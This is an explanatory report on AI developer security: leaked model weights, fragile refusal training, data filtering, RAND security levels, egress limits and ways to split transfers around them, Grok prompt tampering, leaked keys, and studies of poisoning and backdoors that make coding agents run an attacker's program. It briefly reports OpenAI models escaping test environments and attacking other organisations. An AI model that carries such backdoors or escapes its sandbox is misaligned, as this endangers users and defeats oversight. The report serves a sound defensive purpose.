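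Even a very large leaked model could be run on rented hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 GB of memory. An Nvidia H200, a chip made for data centres, has 141 GB, so a server with eight of them has 1,128 GB, barely enough to hold the model. Companies rent out such servers by the hour. One server could not handle a commercial service's traffic, but a criminal group or an intelligence agency would not need to serve that many users.

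Unauthorised use of a hosted model is less serious than a leak of its weights, because the operator can end it. *Outsiders breached Anthropic's Claude Mythos*, a brief news summary, relays a report that people used Mythos without permission on the day Anthropic revealed it, when only about 40 selected companies were supposed to have access. Anthropic was investigating and had no evidence that the breach extended beyond a supplier's systems. The summary does not mention stolen weights.

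A weight leak can eventually affect the original service too. Someone with a copy can search in private for prompts that get past the model's refusals, then try them on the official version.

### The known cases

By December 2026, no developer or government had publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. This is only modestly reassuring, because a company may not notice a theft or may choose not to announce it. OpenAI, for example, did not announce the 2023 intrusion into its messaging system. The publicly known weight leaks involved smaller, older or more specialised models.

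The weights of image models from NovelAI, which sells AI tools for writing stories and making pictures, leaked in October 2022. The company said that someone had broken into its GitHub and secondary repositories, and the files soon circulated on file-sharing networks. Hobbyists ran the models on their own computers and blended them with others, so parts of NovelAI's work survived in models with different names. However, NovelAI had built its image generator on Stable Diffusion, which was already free to download, so people could generate images without supervision before the leak. The leak gave them a better tool for one style of picture.

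In February 2023, Meta announced its language model LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, in March, someone leaked the weights by posting a download link on the forum 4chan. LLaMA had not received the later training that teaches a chatbot to refuse requests, so the main safeguard the leak removed was Meta's control over who could use the model.

Programmers were soon running small versions of LLaMA on laptops, and academics and hobbyists trained it to follow instructions. Critics had also expected spam and fraud. No disaster has been well documented, but this does not prove that the leak was harmless, because misuse on private computers leaves little trace. Meta still released later Llama models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to the public that same year, according to VentureBeat.

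In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed within days that an employee of one of Mistral's early customers had leaked it. It was a compressed copy of an older Mistral model built on Meta's Llama 2. Mistral had watermarked the copy, which can help a company identify who leaked a model but can't undo the leak. Mensch did not demand that the uploader remove the model and suggested crediting Mistral.

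The LLaMA and miqu leaks both seem to have started with people who had received the files legitimately. A developer that gives its weights to outsiders depends on their security and honesty, however well it protects its own servers.

### Models in other companies' hands

Fireworks AI runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, including the coding company Cursor. It had two breaches in October 2026. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that the company discovered the first on 6 October and later attributed it to a well-known criminal group that hacks for money. The intruders had used an employee's credentials.

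Fireworks first announced that it had found no evidence of access to customers' models. On 9 November it revised that statement, saying the breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Cybernews' *Uber confirms data breach exposing thousands of drivers’ personal information* describes the material as certain customers' model weights and datasets.

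"Incomplete" could mean that customers were still training the models, or that the intruders reached only some of the files. Fireworks specialises in running open-weight models, so many of these were probably public models that customers were adapting. A thief could have downloaded the originals for free. From those models, the theft would add only the customers' changes, and perhaps traces of the private data used to make them.

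TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks saw the first breach as "LLMjacking", in which thieves use someone else's paid access to AI models and leave the victim with the bill. The criminals may therefore not have wanted the models themselves. Google traced more than $100,000 of LLMjacking costs to one Chinese group. The clearest harm from the Fireworks breach was to privacy. Uber, a Fireworks customer, notified thousands of drivers that the intruders had obtained their personal data. Notices in three US states alone covered 7,870 people.

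The second breach began on 23 October, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they ran their own program on those machines. A person familiar with the incident told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some with customer data.

Security researchers had shown two years earlier that companies hosting models for many customers were vulnerable. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how researchers at the security company Wiz tested Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core. They uploaded malicious models, escaped from the containers that were supposed to separate customers, and reached other customers' private models and data on all three services. The providers fixed the flaws. Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, warned that containers were not a strong enough barrier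 between customers.

### Why trained safeguards come off easily

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove the safeguards trained into it with a small amount of further training, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building the model. Refusal training usually leaves the model's knowledge in place. A 2023 study by Jain and others, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, compared the effect of such training to a thin "wrapper" over the model's underlying abilities.

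Researchers have tried to make a model's safeguards harder to remove. One method, called circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing when it deals with a harmful subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that methods of this kind consistently failed within several hundred steps of retraining intended to remove the safeguards, often sooner. A step is one small adjustment to the weights, and building a model takes far more than several hundred of them.

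In their tests, circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that adapted such a model to its own documents might therefore disable the safeguard by accident. Someone who stole the model may likewise not need dangerous material, or much expertise, to undo the developer's work.

### Leaving the knowledge out

*Deep Ignorance* tested a different approach, keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data so that the model never learns it. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, used biological threats as its example.

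Their filter worked in two stages. They first used a language model to extract key terms from about 24,000 scientific papers, then scanned the training data for documents with at least two of these terms. More than 90 percent of documents passed without further checks. A second model, trained on examples labelled by experts, judged the rest. The filter used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the second stage and deleted every document the first stage flagged, between 8 and 10 percent of the total.

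They then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (pieces of words). They tested the models' knowledge with a public set of multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons. The original set was a poor test because always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. So the researchers dropped the questions that models could answer without seeing the question itself, and also tested the models without listing the options.

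The filtered models did poorly on these questions but about as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated subjects. The researchers also attacked the filtered models by retraining them on up to 300 million tokens of biology text in 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning what the filter had removed. This was more than ten times as much retraining as the earlier safeguards had withstood. Training on ordinary text did not restore the knowledge either.

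Those 300 million tokens are only about 0.05 percent of the text used to train the model, and the attack took 17 hours on two H200 chips. A determined thief could afford far more. The experiment shows that filtering makes dangerous knowledge more expensive to restore, but not how much a well-funded state would have to spend.

A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. But no combination of the two methods withstood an attack that both retrained the model and supplied the text. The researchers note that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without the model's help, which limits how much danger this weakness adds.

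The researchers mixed false information about biological threats into the training data, hoping that the model would learn errors in place of facts. This approach did no better than filtering alone and sometimes raised the filtered models' scores.

Several other limits matter for a frontier model. The test models were small, and the researchers did not try to make them competitive with the best models of their size. The questions measured factual knowledge, not whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. Filtering also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because attacking software takes much of the same knowledge as writing and repairing it. Removing everything useful to an attacker would probably make a model worse at programming.

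Filtering also has to happen before training, so a developer can't add it to a model that has already leaked. Several large developers have mentioned filtering their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had said precisely what it removed or how well the filtering worked. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection would remain if one of those companies' weights leaked.

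### What a leak adds to the models anyone can download

The risk from a weight leak depends partly on what people can download legally. Suppose a developer finishes a model on 1 January and starts selling access on 1 April. A comparable open-weight model appears on 1 October.

| Date of the leak | How long the thief has an uncontrolled model that others cannot download |
|---|---|
| 1 January | 9 months |
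| 1 April | 6 months |
| 1 August | 2 months |
| After 1 October | Little or no time |

O'Brien and colleagues, drawing on research from 2024, estimate that open-weight models usually lag by six to 12 months. Epoch AI's estimate that Chinese models trail American ones by an average of seven months is also relevant, since several leading Chinese developers publish their weights. With a lag of this length, open-weight models would probably match a model already on sale within a year, so a leak of its weights makes that level of capability openly available sooner.

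The Stanford and Princeton scholars whom VentureBeat quoted in 2023 similarly argued that evidence of the marginal risk from open models "remains quite limited". William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, told the same outlet that it was "too late" to worry about leaked weights because capable models were already free. Anthropic's Jason Clinton agreed that the open models of the time did not pose the biggest risks, but he was concerned about the models that would come later.

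These arguments are weaker when the lag is measured on general benchmarks, because two models with the same average score may differ greatly in a dangerous skill. The developer of a hosted model may also leave dangerous knowledge in the model and rely on server-side filters to keep it from users, while the developer of an open-weight model may remove that knowledge before release. If the hosted model's weights then leak, it is more dangerous than an open model with the same score.

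Even six months can matter. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, an attacker who has it for that long can break into many systems before defenders get comparable help. Heather Frase of Georgetown University also pointed out to VentureBeat that faulty open-source software mostly harms those who install it, whereas a misused model usually harms other people, such as the targets of a scam, who can't protect themselves by choosing not to download it.

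The case for keeping weights secret is strongest when a developer withholds a model because it considers the model too dangerous to sell. If a model is already on sale, criminals can try to get harmful help through the developer's service, so a leak mainly removes the filters and the risk of a ban. Most people have no access to a withheld model, so a leak gives the thief its capabilities without those controls.

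A leak of model weights could also remove the head start that a limited release gives defenders. Anthropic first released Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, who could use it to find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar tool. If the weights had leaked in the first week, attackers would have been searching for the same flaws at the same time, but a leak a year later might come after many of the repairs were complete.

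However, a developer's decision to withhold a model does not prove that the model is uniquely dangerous. Critics claimed that cheaper and open-weight models could reproduce the discoveries Anthropic had showcased. If so, a leak of Mythos would have added less danger than Anthropic's caution implied. The danger a leak adds depends on how much more harm an attacker could do with the leaked model than with the best model already available for download. Companies rarely publish enough test results for outsiders to make that comparison.

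### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report on securing weights has shaped much of the later discussion. It focused on weights because they "uniquely represent the result of many different costly and challenging prerequisites", according to an early version quoted by VentureBeat. That version identified about 40 ways to steal weights, from bribing employees to tampering with suppliers' software. RAND found evidence that attackers were already using such methods elsewhere.

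RAND sorted attackers into five groups and defined a security level for each. A developer at a given level should be able to stop the corresponding group and all weaker ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | RAND's rough picture of a single operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
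| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their routine work | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, pursuing a top priority | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels require good ordinary security, while the higher ones require measures that slow a developer's own research, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely watched systems, sharply reducing how many people can access them, and encrypting them even while the model is running. RAND considered the fifth level unachievable at the time and expected developers to need help from national-security agencies to reach it.

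The report was more about future models than existing ones. Sella Nevo, one of its lead writers, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that models could plausibly become significant for national security within two years. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make weapons capable of mass harm. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT Agent. Nevo's forecast holds up well, although both companies were acting out of caution and had not proven a danger.

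Later work has filled some gaps. For example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the analysis to training methods. The descriptions of attackers are more dated, because they define strength by people, time and money, and AI agents can now do part of the work, as Claude did for the researchers who reached OpenAI's code repository. A budget that paid for an SL2 attack in 2024 may now pay for a stronger one, so a developer that met a given level then may no longer meet it.

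### Using the files' size against a thief

Because model weights are large, a developer can make them harder to steal by limiting how much data may leave the computers that hold them. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, called egress bandwidth controls, as part of the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.

The principle works because a language model takes up far more space than its answers. Suppose a server produces 10,000 tokens a second for all its users together, and each token takes up about four bytes of text. If the developer lets the server send out no more than that:

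- 10,000 tokens × 4 bytes = 40 kB per second
- 40 kB × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 GB per day
- 1 TB ÷ 3.5 GB per day ≈ 290 days

An intruder who took over the server would need more than nine months to send out a terabyte of weights, even if the server stopped serving customers. The developer would have time to notice and might replace the model with a newer one before the theft was complete, although an old model can still be worth stealing.

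A thief could cut the 290-day transfer to about 145 days by compressing the weights to half their size, with some loss of quality. Sending a different part from each of 100 servers would cut the 290 days to about three. The developer therefore has to add up the traffic from all its servers and look for small amounts of extra data leaving each one. The thief could also hide pieces of the weights in what look like normal answers, which makes the total harder to interpret.

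The limit also has to cover every place where the weights are stored. Developers copy them between data centres and sometimes to cloud partners, and those transfers need a fast connection. An attacker who controls that connection, or an employee who can approve transfers, may avoid the limit. Someone who steals a storage drive may avoid it too. Developers therefore also need physical security and a rule that no one can approve a large transfer alone.

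Limits on outgoing data do almost nothing to protect source code. At 40 kB per second, the source map that exposed Claude Code would take about 25 minutes to send, and all 5 GB of the repositories stolen from Mistral would take about a day and a half. A key that opens a developer's systems is so short that no practical limit on traffic would stop it.

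## Leaked keys and the power to change what a model does

A leaked key can do more harm than an entire stolen repository if it lets its holder change something such as the code, the system prompt or the training data. Such a change is a breach of integrity and can alter the model's answers for everyone at once, which a breach of confidentiality alone does not do. The clearest example so far of a breach of integrity, at xAI, did not start with a leak.

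### Two changes to Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok also replies to posts on the social network X. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, it began telling people about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about something unrelated, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. xAI traced the replies to an unauthorised change in the system prompt that Grok used on X. In a statement carried by IT-Online, it said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

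xAI already had a review process for prompt changes, but whoever made this one had got around it, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported. The company reversed the change without saying what had happened to the staff involved. Grok's weights had stayed the same throughout. By editing its instructions, someone had changed what Grok told users across X, which a thief with a private copy of the weights could not have done.

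xAI responded by making the prompts less secret. It began publishing them on GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change, and promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. Its reason for leaving prompts unprotected, in a statement Willison quotes, was that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do". Publication makes it easier to search a prompt for gaps, but secrecy would not have prevented the May incident, and a public record gives outsiders a chance to notice the next bad change.

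The July episode showed how limited that chance was. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI added a published instruction that Grok should "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025). Another new instruction told it to assume that media viewpoints were biased. Users noticed, and by the morning of 8 July, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) had reported their complaints. That day, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" instruction only after this, according to *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (Michigan Public, 2025).

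xAI later blamed different text. Its apology, quoted in KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), attributed the posts to an update in code "upstream" of the bot, which it called "independent of the underlying language model". The update took effect at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. It was active for 16 hours, so it ended at about 3 pm the next day.

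xAI's engineers experimented with the wording of the instructions to find the cause and identified three passages, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human". Matching a post's tone is harmless when replying to most posts, but not when replying to an extremist one.

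Willison could not find the passage about offending people in the history of xAI's published prompts. The company was updating the public copy by hand, and he recommended automating the updates. Readers can catch a bad instruction only if the published text is the text that Grok receives. xAI said it had deleted the old code and reorganised the system, and that it would publish the new prompt.

The claim that the problem was independent of the model is only partly convincing. xAI reported no change to the weights, but none of the three passages mentions Hitler or Jews. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the toxic replies did not surprise him because developers initially train such models on unfiltered online data. The new instructions seem to have brought out something the model had already learned, and a model with different training might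 have followed them without praising Hitler.

### Using a model without its weights

Some keys let outsiders use a model but not change it. In 2025, an xAI employee accidentally published such a key in a GitHub repository. GitGuardian, a company that searches public code for exposed keys, alerted the employee on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team, according to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025).

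GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 private or specially adapted models. They included an unreleased version called grok-2.5V, a research model, one named "tweet-rejector" and another that xAI seemed to have trained further on data from SpaceX. Anyone with the key could send requests to these models under the employee's identity. They could have collected answers for distillation or tried to extract private information from the training data. Philippe Caturegli of the security consultancy Seralys, who first publicised the exposure, saw no sign that the key gave access to government or user data.

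Carole Winqwist, marketing chief at GitGuardian, which sells protection against exposed keys, said that an attacker could alter a model to serve their purposes or try to insert code into xAI's software. The published findings do not support this, because they describe permission to query models, not to edit them.

The repository disappeared from GitHub a few hours after GitGuardian warned the security team. Removing it would not have stopped anyone who had already copied the key, and KrebsOnSecurity did not report when xAI disabled the key. It is not known whether anyone used it. In July of that year, Marko Elez of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency published another xAI key, which gave access to more than four dozen models, according to KrebsOnSecurity. Elez did not work for xAI, so the company could not have prevented this leak just by monitoring its own employees'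 repositories.

Members of a private online forum gained unauthorized access to a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April 2026. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg saw screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that they could use the model.

One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access. Fortune (2026) reported that the group then guessed where to find the model, using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a start-up involved in AI training. That information contained no weights and may have looked unimportant, but it helped the group reach a model that Anthropic was trying to keep from the public.

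The group was still using Mythos when Bloomberg published its report on 21 April, two weeks after the group gained access. Bloomberg's source said the members had not used it for cyberattacks. The demonstration could not prove this, because it showed what they could do but not everything they had done. According to The Next Web, Anthropic told reporters it had no evidence of any effect on its core systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre (Cal-CSIC), records that Anthropic later said it had revoked the access.

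The members had no reported way to retrain the model or change it for the approved partners. But they could use it for two weeks, long enough to look for flaws in other companies' software if they had wanted to. It is unclear how closely Anthropic was monitoring their requests. Anthropic first said it was investigating "a report", which suggests it may have learned of the problem from journalists.

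### Passing as the developer

Other credentials let a thief impersonate the developer. A software company signs its programs with a secret key, and a customer's phone or computer uses the matching certificate to check who made a program and whether anyone has altered it since. Someone who steals the key can make a malicious program look like the company's.

OpenAI faced this danger in May 2026, when the TanStack attack reached two of its employees' devices. The attackers had spread 84 malicious packages (Paganini, 2026, *OpenAI hit by supply chain attack linked to malicious TanStack packages*). At OpenAI, they entered internal repositories that contained signing material, which ThaiCERT reported included certificates for iOS, macOS, Windows and Android.

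The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the attack had not compromised user data, production systems or intellectual property. OpenAI said in the same announcement that source-code repositories had been accessed without authorisation and credentials stolen from them. Its statement about intellectual property presumably meant that it had found no sign of anyone copying the code itself.

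OpenAI also found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates or altered its published software, according to VPN Central's *OpenAI says two employee devices were hit*. It replaced the certificates anyway and worked with operating system makers to block new notarisations with the old ones. Notarisation is Apple's automated check of a Mac program before people install it. Mac users had until 12 June to update their OpenAI applications.

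Even with a working certificate, the thieves would have had to persuade people to install a fake application. That application could have stolen passwords, recorded conversations or changed a user's requests before sending them on. The model on OpenAI's servers would have stayed the same, as Mistral's models did when attackers contaminated the company's software packages.

### Changing what a model learns

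People can also try to change a model without breaking into the developer's systems. Much of its training text comes from the public web, so someone can publish harmful documents and hope the developer collects them. This is called data poisoning. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the usual assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would require a huge number of documents for a large model. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through the data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed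 by the trigger and random gibberish. The backdoor counted as working if the trigger made the finished model produce gibberish and the model otherwise wrote normally.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size tested, even though those documents made up a much smaller share of the largest model's data. The table uses the study's ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter and its average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

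| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the backdoor was more dangerous. They taught a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to refuse harmful requests unless the requests included a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether this worked, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. Fine-tuning data would be harder for an attacker to reach because developers often assemble it privately, but some of it comes from outside contractors.

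The study doesn't show that 250 web pages could corrupt a frontier model, since producing gibberish is a simple behaviour and the largest model had only 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Anthropic added in its own account that an attacker's main difficulty is getting documents into the training data, since someone who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

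Two later studies examined how much of a poisoning attack's effect survives further training, with different results. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested poisoned comments in public discussions, meant to make a model prefer one named thing over another. The highest dose made the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, favour the promoted answer 18.6 percentage points more often. After training to follow instructions, this fell to 7.4 points, about 40 percent of the original effect. The attack was weaker in larger models, and those with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent of the effect.

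Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite for a backdoor in coding agents. When triggered, the backdoor made an agent issue a command to download and run an attacker's program. They poisoned only the first stage of training. With the more effective of two triggers, the largest agent (4 billion parameters) issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test prompts, compared with 13.1 percent for the smallest (600 million).

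For these results, Hu and colleagues used 100 million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion, or 0.1 percent. That is about 240 times as many tokens as in 250 of the earlier study's documents. They also tried 2,500 documents with the less effective trigger, in a single training run. The agent then issued the command on 1.4 percent of prompts, a low rate that could still matter for a product with millions of users.

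These two studies may disagree about model size because one measured a general preference and the other a specific backdoor. Later training includes many ordinary conversations that could correct the preference, but it may never include the backdoor's trigger. Neither study tested a model near frontier size, so it is unclear which pattern would hold at that size.

None of these attacks requires a leak, but stolen research code could help an attacker by revealing which websites a developer collects data from and which documents its filters reject. An intruder who can write directly to the stored training data has a greater advantage, because the poisoned documents bypass collection and filtering.

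### What review would have to miss

A change to a prompt can affect the next answer, whereas a change to training code affects only models trained afterwards. A malicious change would have to get past several obstacles before it reached the public:

1. The attacker needs an account that can propose or make changes. Hacktron's researchers got this far at OpenAI, which did not accept their proposed edit.
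2. A reviewer has to approve the change, or the attacker has to avoid the review, as someone did with Grok's prompt in May 2025.
3. The engineers who run the training must overlook its effects. A few hundred bad documents among billions would probably not show up in their usual measurements.
4. The effect has to survive the later stages of training.
5. The developer's tests before release must fail to set it off.

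Testing, the last obstacle, can miss a poisoned model. The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests of ability, and without the trigger they issued the malicious command in at most 0.06 percent of samples. A tester who doesn't know the trigger could run thousands of ordinary tasks and see nothing wrong.

Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that code review, later training and final tests each let through one malicious change in five. If they fail independently, eight in 1,000 malicious changes reach the public (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). An attacker who steals an account that can approve its own changes bypasses review, which raises the figure to 40 in 1,000. This is why a credential that bypasses review is much more dangerous than one that only allows reading.

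Automated checks on where software came from can fail too. According to ThaiCERT, the malware in the TanStack campaign could create valid certificates of origin for its malicious packages. Such a certificate shows which system built a package, but it is no evidence that the package is safe if an attacker controls that system. A developer that trusted the certificate could bring malicious code into its training systems even if none of its engineers had written or reviewed a suspicious line.

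None of the known breaches involved a confirmed change to a frontier model's training code or data. Repairing such a change would take longer than correcting a prompt. xAI's faulty instructions were active for 16 hours, but a developer with a poisoned model would first have to work out when the poisoning began. It might then have to return to an earlier copy of the weights or repeat part of the training.

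Because developers can't guarantee clean training data, Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before it takes them. Coding agents such as Claude Code already have sandboxes and permission checks, which can stop a malicious command whether it comes from a poisoned model or from a stranger's project files.

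## What a code leak shows about how well a developer guards its weights

Many commentators have treated leaks of code and messages as a warning about model weights, reasoning that a company that can't keep its code private probably can't keep its weights private either. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* made this argument about the July intrusion. It mentioned that foreign adversaries might steal weights, then said that if a firm as small as Hacktron could break into OpenAI within days, an enemy state probably could too.

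A senior Trump administration official reasoned the same way after the start-up Cathedral Systems broke into some of Anthropic's internal systems. If "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the official said, then "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind". TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, which reported the remark, objected that Cathedral specialises in cyber operations for the US military and government.

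Others drew conclusions only about Anthropic's general habits. Roy Paz of LayerX told Nolan that large companies usually require several checks before a release, and that Anthropic seemed to lack them. Axios wrote that the Claude Code leak raised further questions about security at a company that presents itself as putting safety first.

Dean Teffer of the security company Arctic Wolf told IT Brew (2026) that the reaction to the Claude Code leak was "a little bit overblown", although he thought the code might help attackers. The person who opened the forum discussion *The Claude Code Source Leak* wrote that the dangerous part of Claude was its weights, which had not leaked.

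The argument from leaked code to vulnerable weights has three steps:

1. The lapse reflects how the company handles security in general.
2. The same practices protect its weights.
3. Therefore, the weights are at risk.

### Whether a lapse reflects general practice

Anthropic had another leak just before it exposed Claude Code's source. *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March 2026 that outsiders could retrieve close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to the company's blog. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, examined the material for Fortune. Many files were unused images and logos, but others described a private retreat for European chief executives and the unreleased Mythos model. Anthropic closed public access to the files after Fortune contacted it. The company told Fortune (2026) that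 "human error" in its website software settings had made the draft about Mythos accessible.

Anthropic also attributed the Claude Code leak to human error. The website software made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private, and in the Claude Code release the team did one manual step incorrectly. Both times, nothing caught the mistake before internal files became public. This is good evidence that Anthropic's procedures for publishing files were weak, but not much evidence about the rest of its security. In the forum discussion, one commenter pointed to these leaks and an earlier leaked memo, and suspected overworked staff or deliberate action. Another thought the code leak was probably a coincidence, because packaging mistakes are easy to make.

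Companies known for secrecy make such mistakes too. In an article about the files, Nolan writes that Apple left debugging files active in its redesigned App Store in late 2025, so anyone with a browser could read the site's code. Almost the same error exposed Claude Code. If careful companies also make this mistake, making it once is weak evidence that a company is careless.

The evidence of a general problem is stronger for OpenAI because it comes from people who worked there. In November 2026, The Indian Express published a Reuters investigation based partly on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said that staff had been raising security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some staff came to believe that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

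One complaint was that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. This was because OpenAI kept most of its code in one repository, and Plumb explains that a single repository does not isolate projects the way separate ones do.

A New York Times investigation from September, carried in DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, described similar priorities in model testing. Two employees emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further protections. Its models later broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations.

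Independent researchers also told the newspaper that OpenAI had at first ignored their reports of flaws, some of which exposed internal messages and code. OpenAI said it had acted on such reports immediately. In Hacktron's case, it confirmed a fix within about 14 hours.

Most of the insiders in these two investigations are anonymous, so readers can't judge their motives or how much they saw. But both news organisations spoke to several people, and the accounts agree that OpenAI often put speed first. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and public critic of the company, said the problem was partly specific to OpenAI but that its competitors were not much better.

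### Whether the same practices protect the weights

Even a company with careless habits may protect its weights separately. Claude Code's source leaked through a package Anthropic built for customers, and the Mythos draft leaked through software for publishing web pages. There was no reason to store weights in either system. OpenAI says its main code repository doesn't contain them either. A developer can keep weights on closely watched servers, with separate rules about who may copy them and how much data may leave, and forgetting a setting in a release tool doesn't bypass those rules.

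A company may also put most of its security effort into the weights because they are its most valuable files, and leave its blog poorly protected. In that case, an exposed draft would be a poor guide to how well the company guards its weights.

Intrusions are more informative than accidental publication, because an intruder has to defeat some defence. Cathedral attacked Anthropic as part of Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar, Cathedral's human researchers tried to get in for a few days and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in after less than 12 hours, through flaws in business software Anthropic had bought from other companies. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages, but not source code or weights.

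Anthropic said the researchers had tried to break its own software before turning to the outside products, according to Inc. Russia, which relayed a Washington Post report. If so, Anthropic defends its own software better than the products it buys, which is some evidence that its defences are separate. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI start-up Cognition, still considered the finding serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security consequences and not disclosing all its activity. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible.

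Hacktron also got into OpenAI through another company's product, the forum software Discourse. "You don't need to find a vulnerability in OpenAI source code itself," Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron told CBS News, because an attacker can look for one in the software that OpenAI depends on. A flaw in a supplier's software could also put weights at risk if that software runs on the servers that store them or on the computers of people allowed to copy them.

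Slack messages may help an intruder find a model's weights, though they can't hold a terabyte of weights themselves. Employees might mention which servers store a model or who can approve a transfer, or they might paste in a key. In April, forum members had already used details of Anthropic's past practices to help them guess where to find Mythos. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, called Cathedral's access to Slack the "scariest hack" of the period and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic both rely heavily on Slack. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили захист за 12 годин*, a developer who resigned from Anthropic in September had criticised the company for discussing critical work on Slack.

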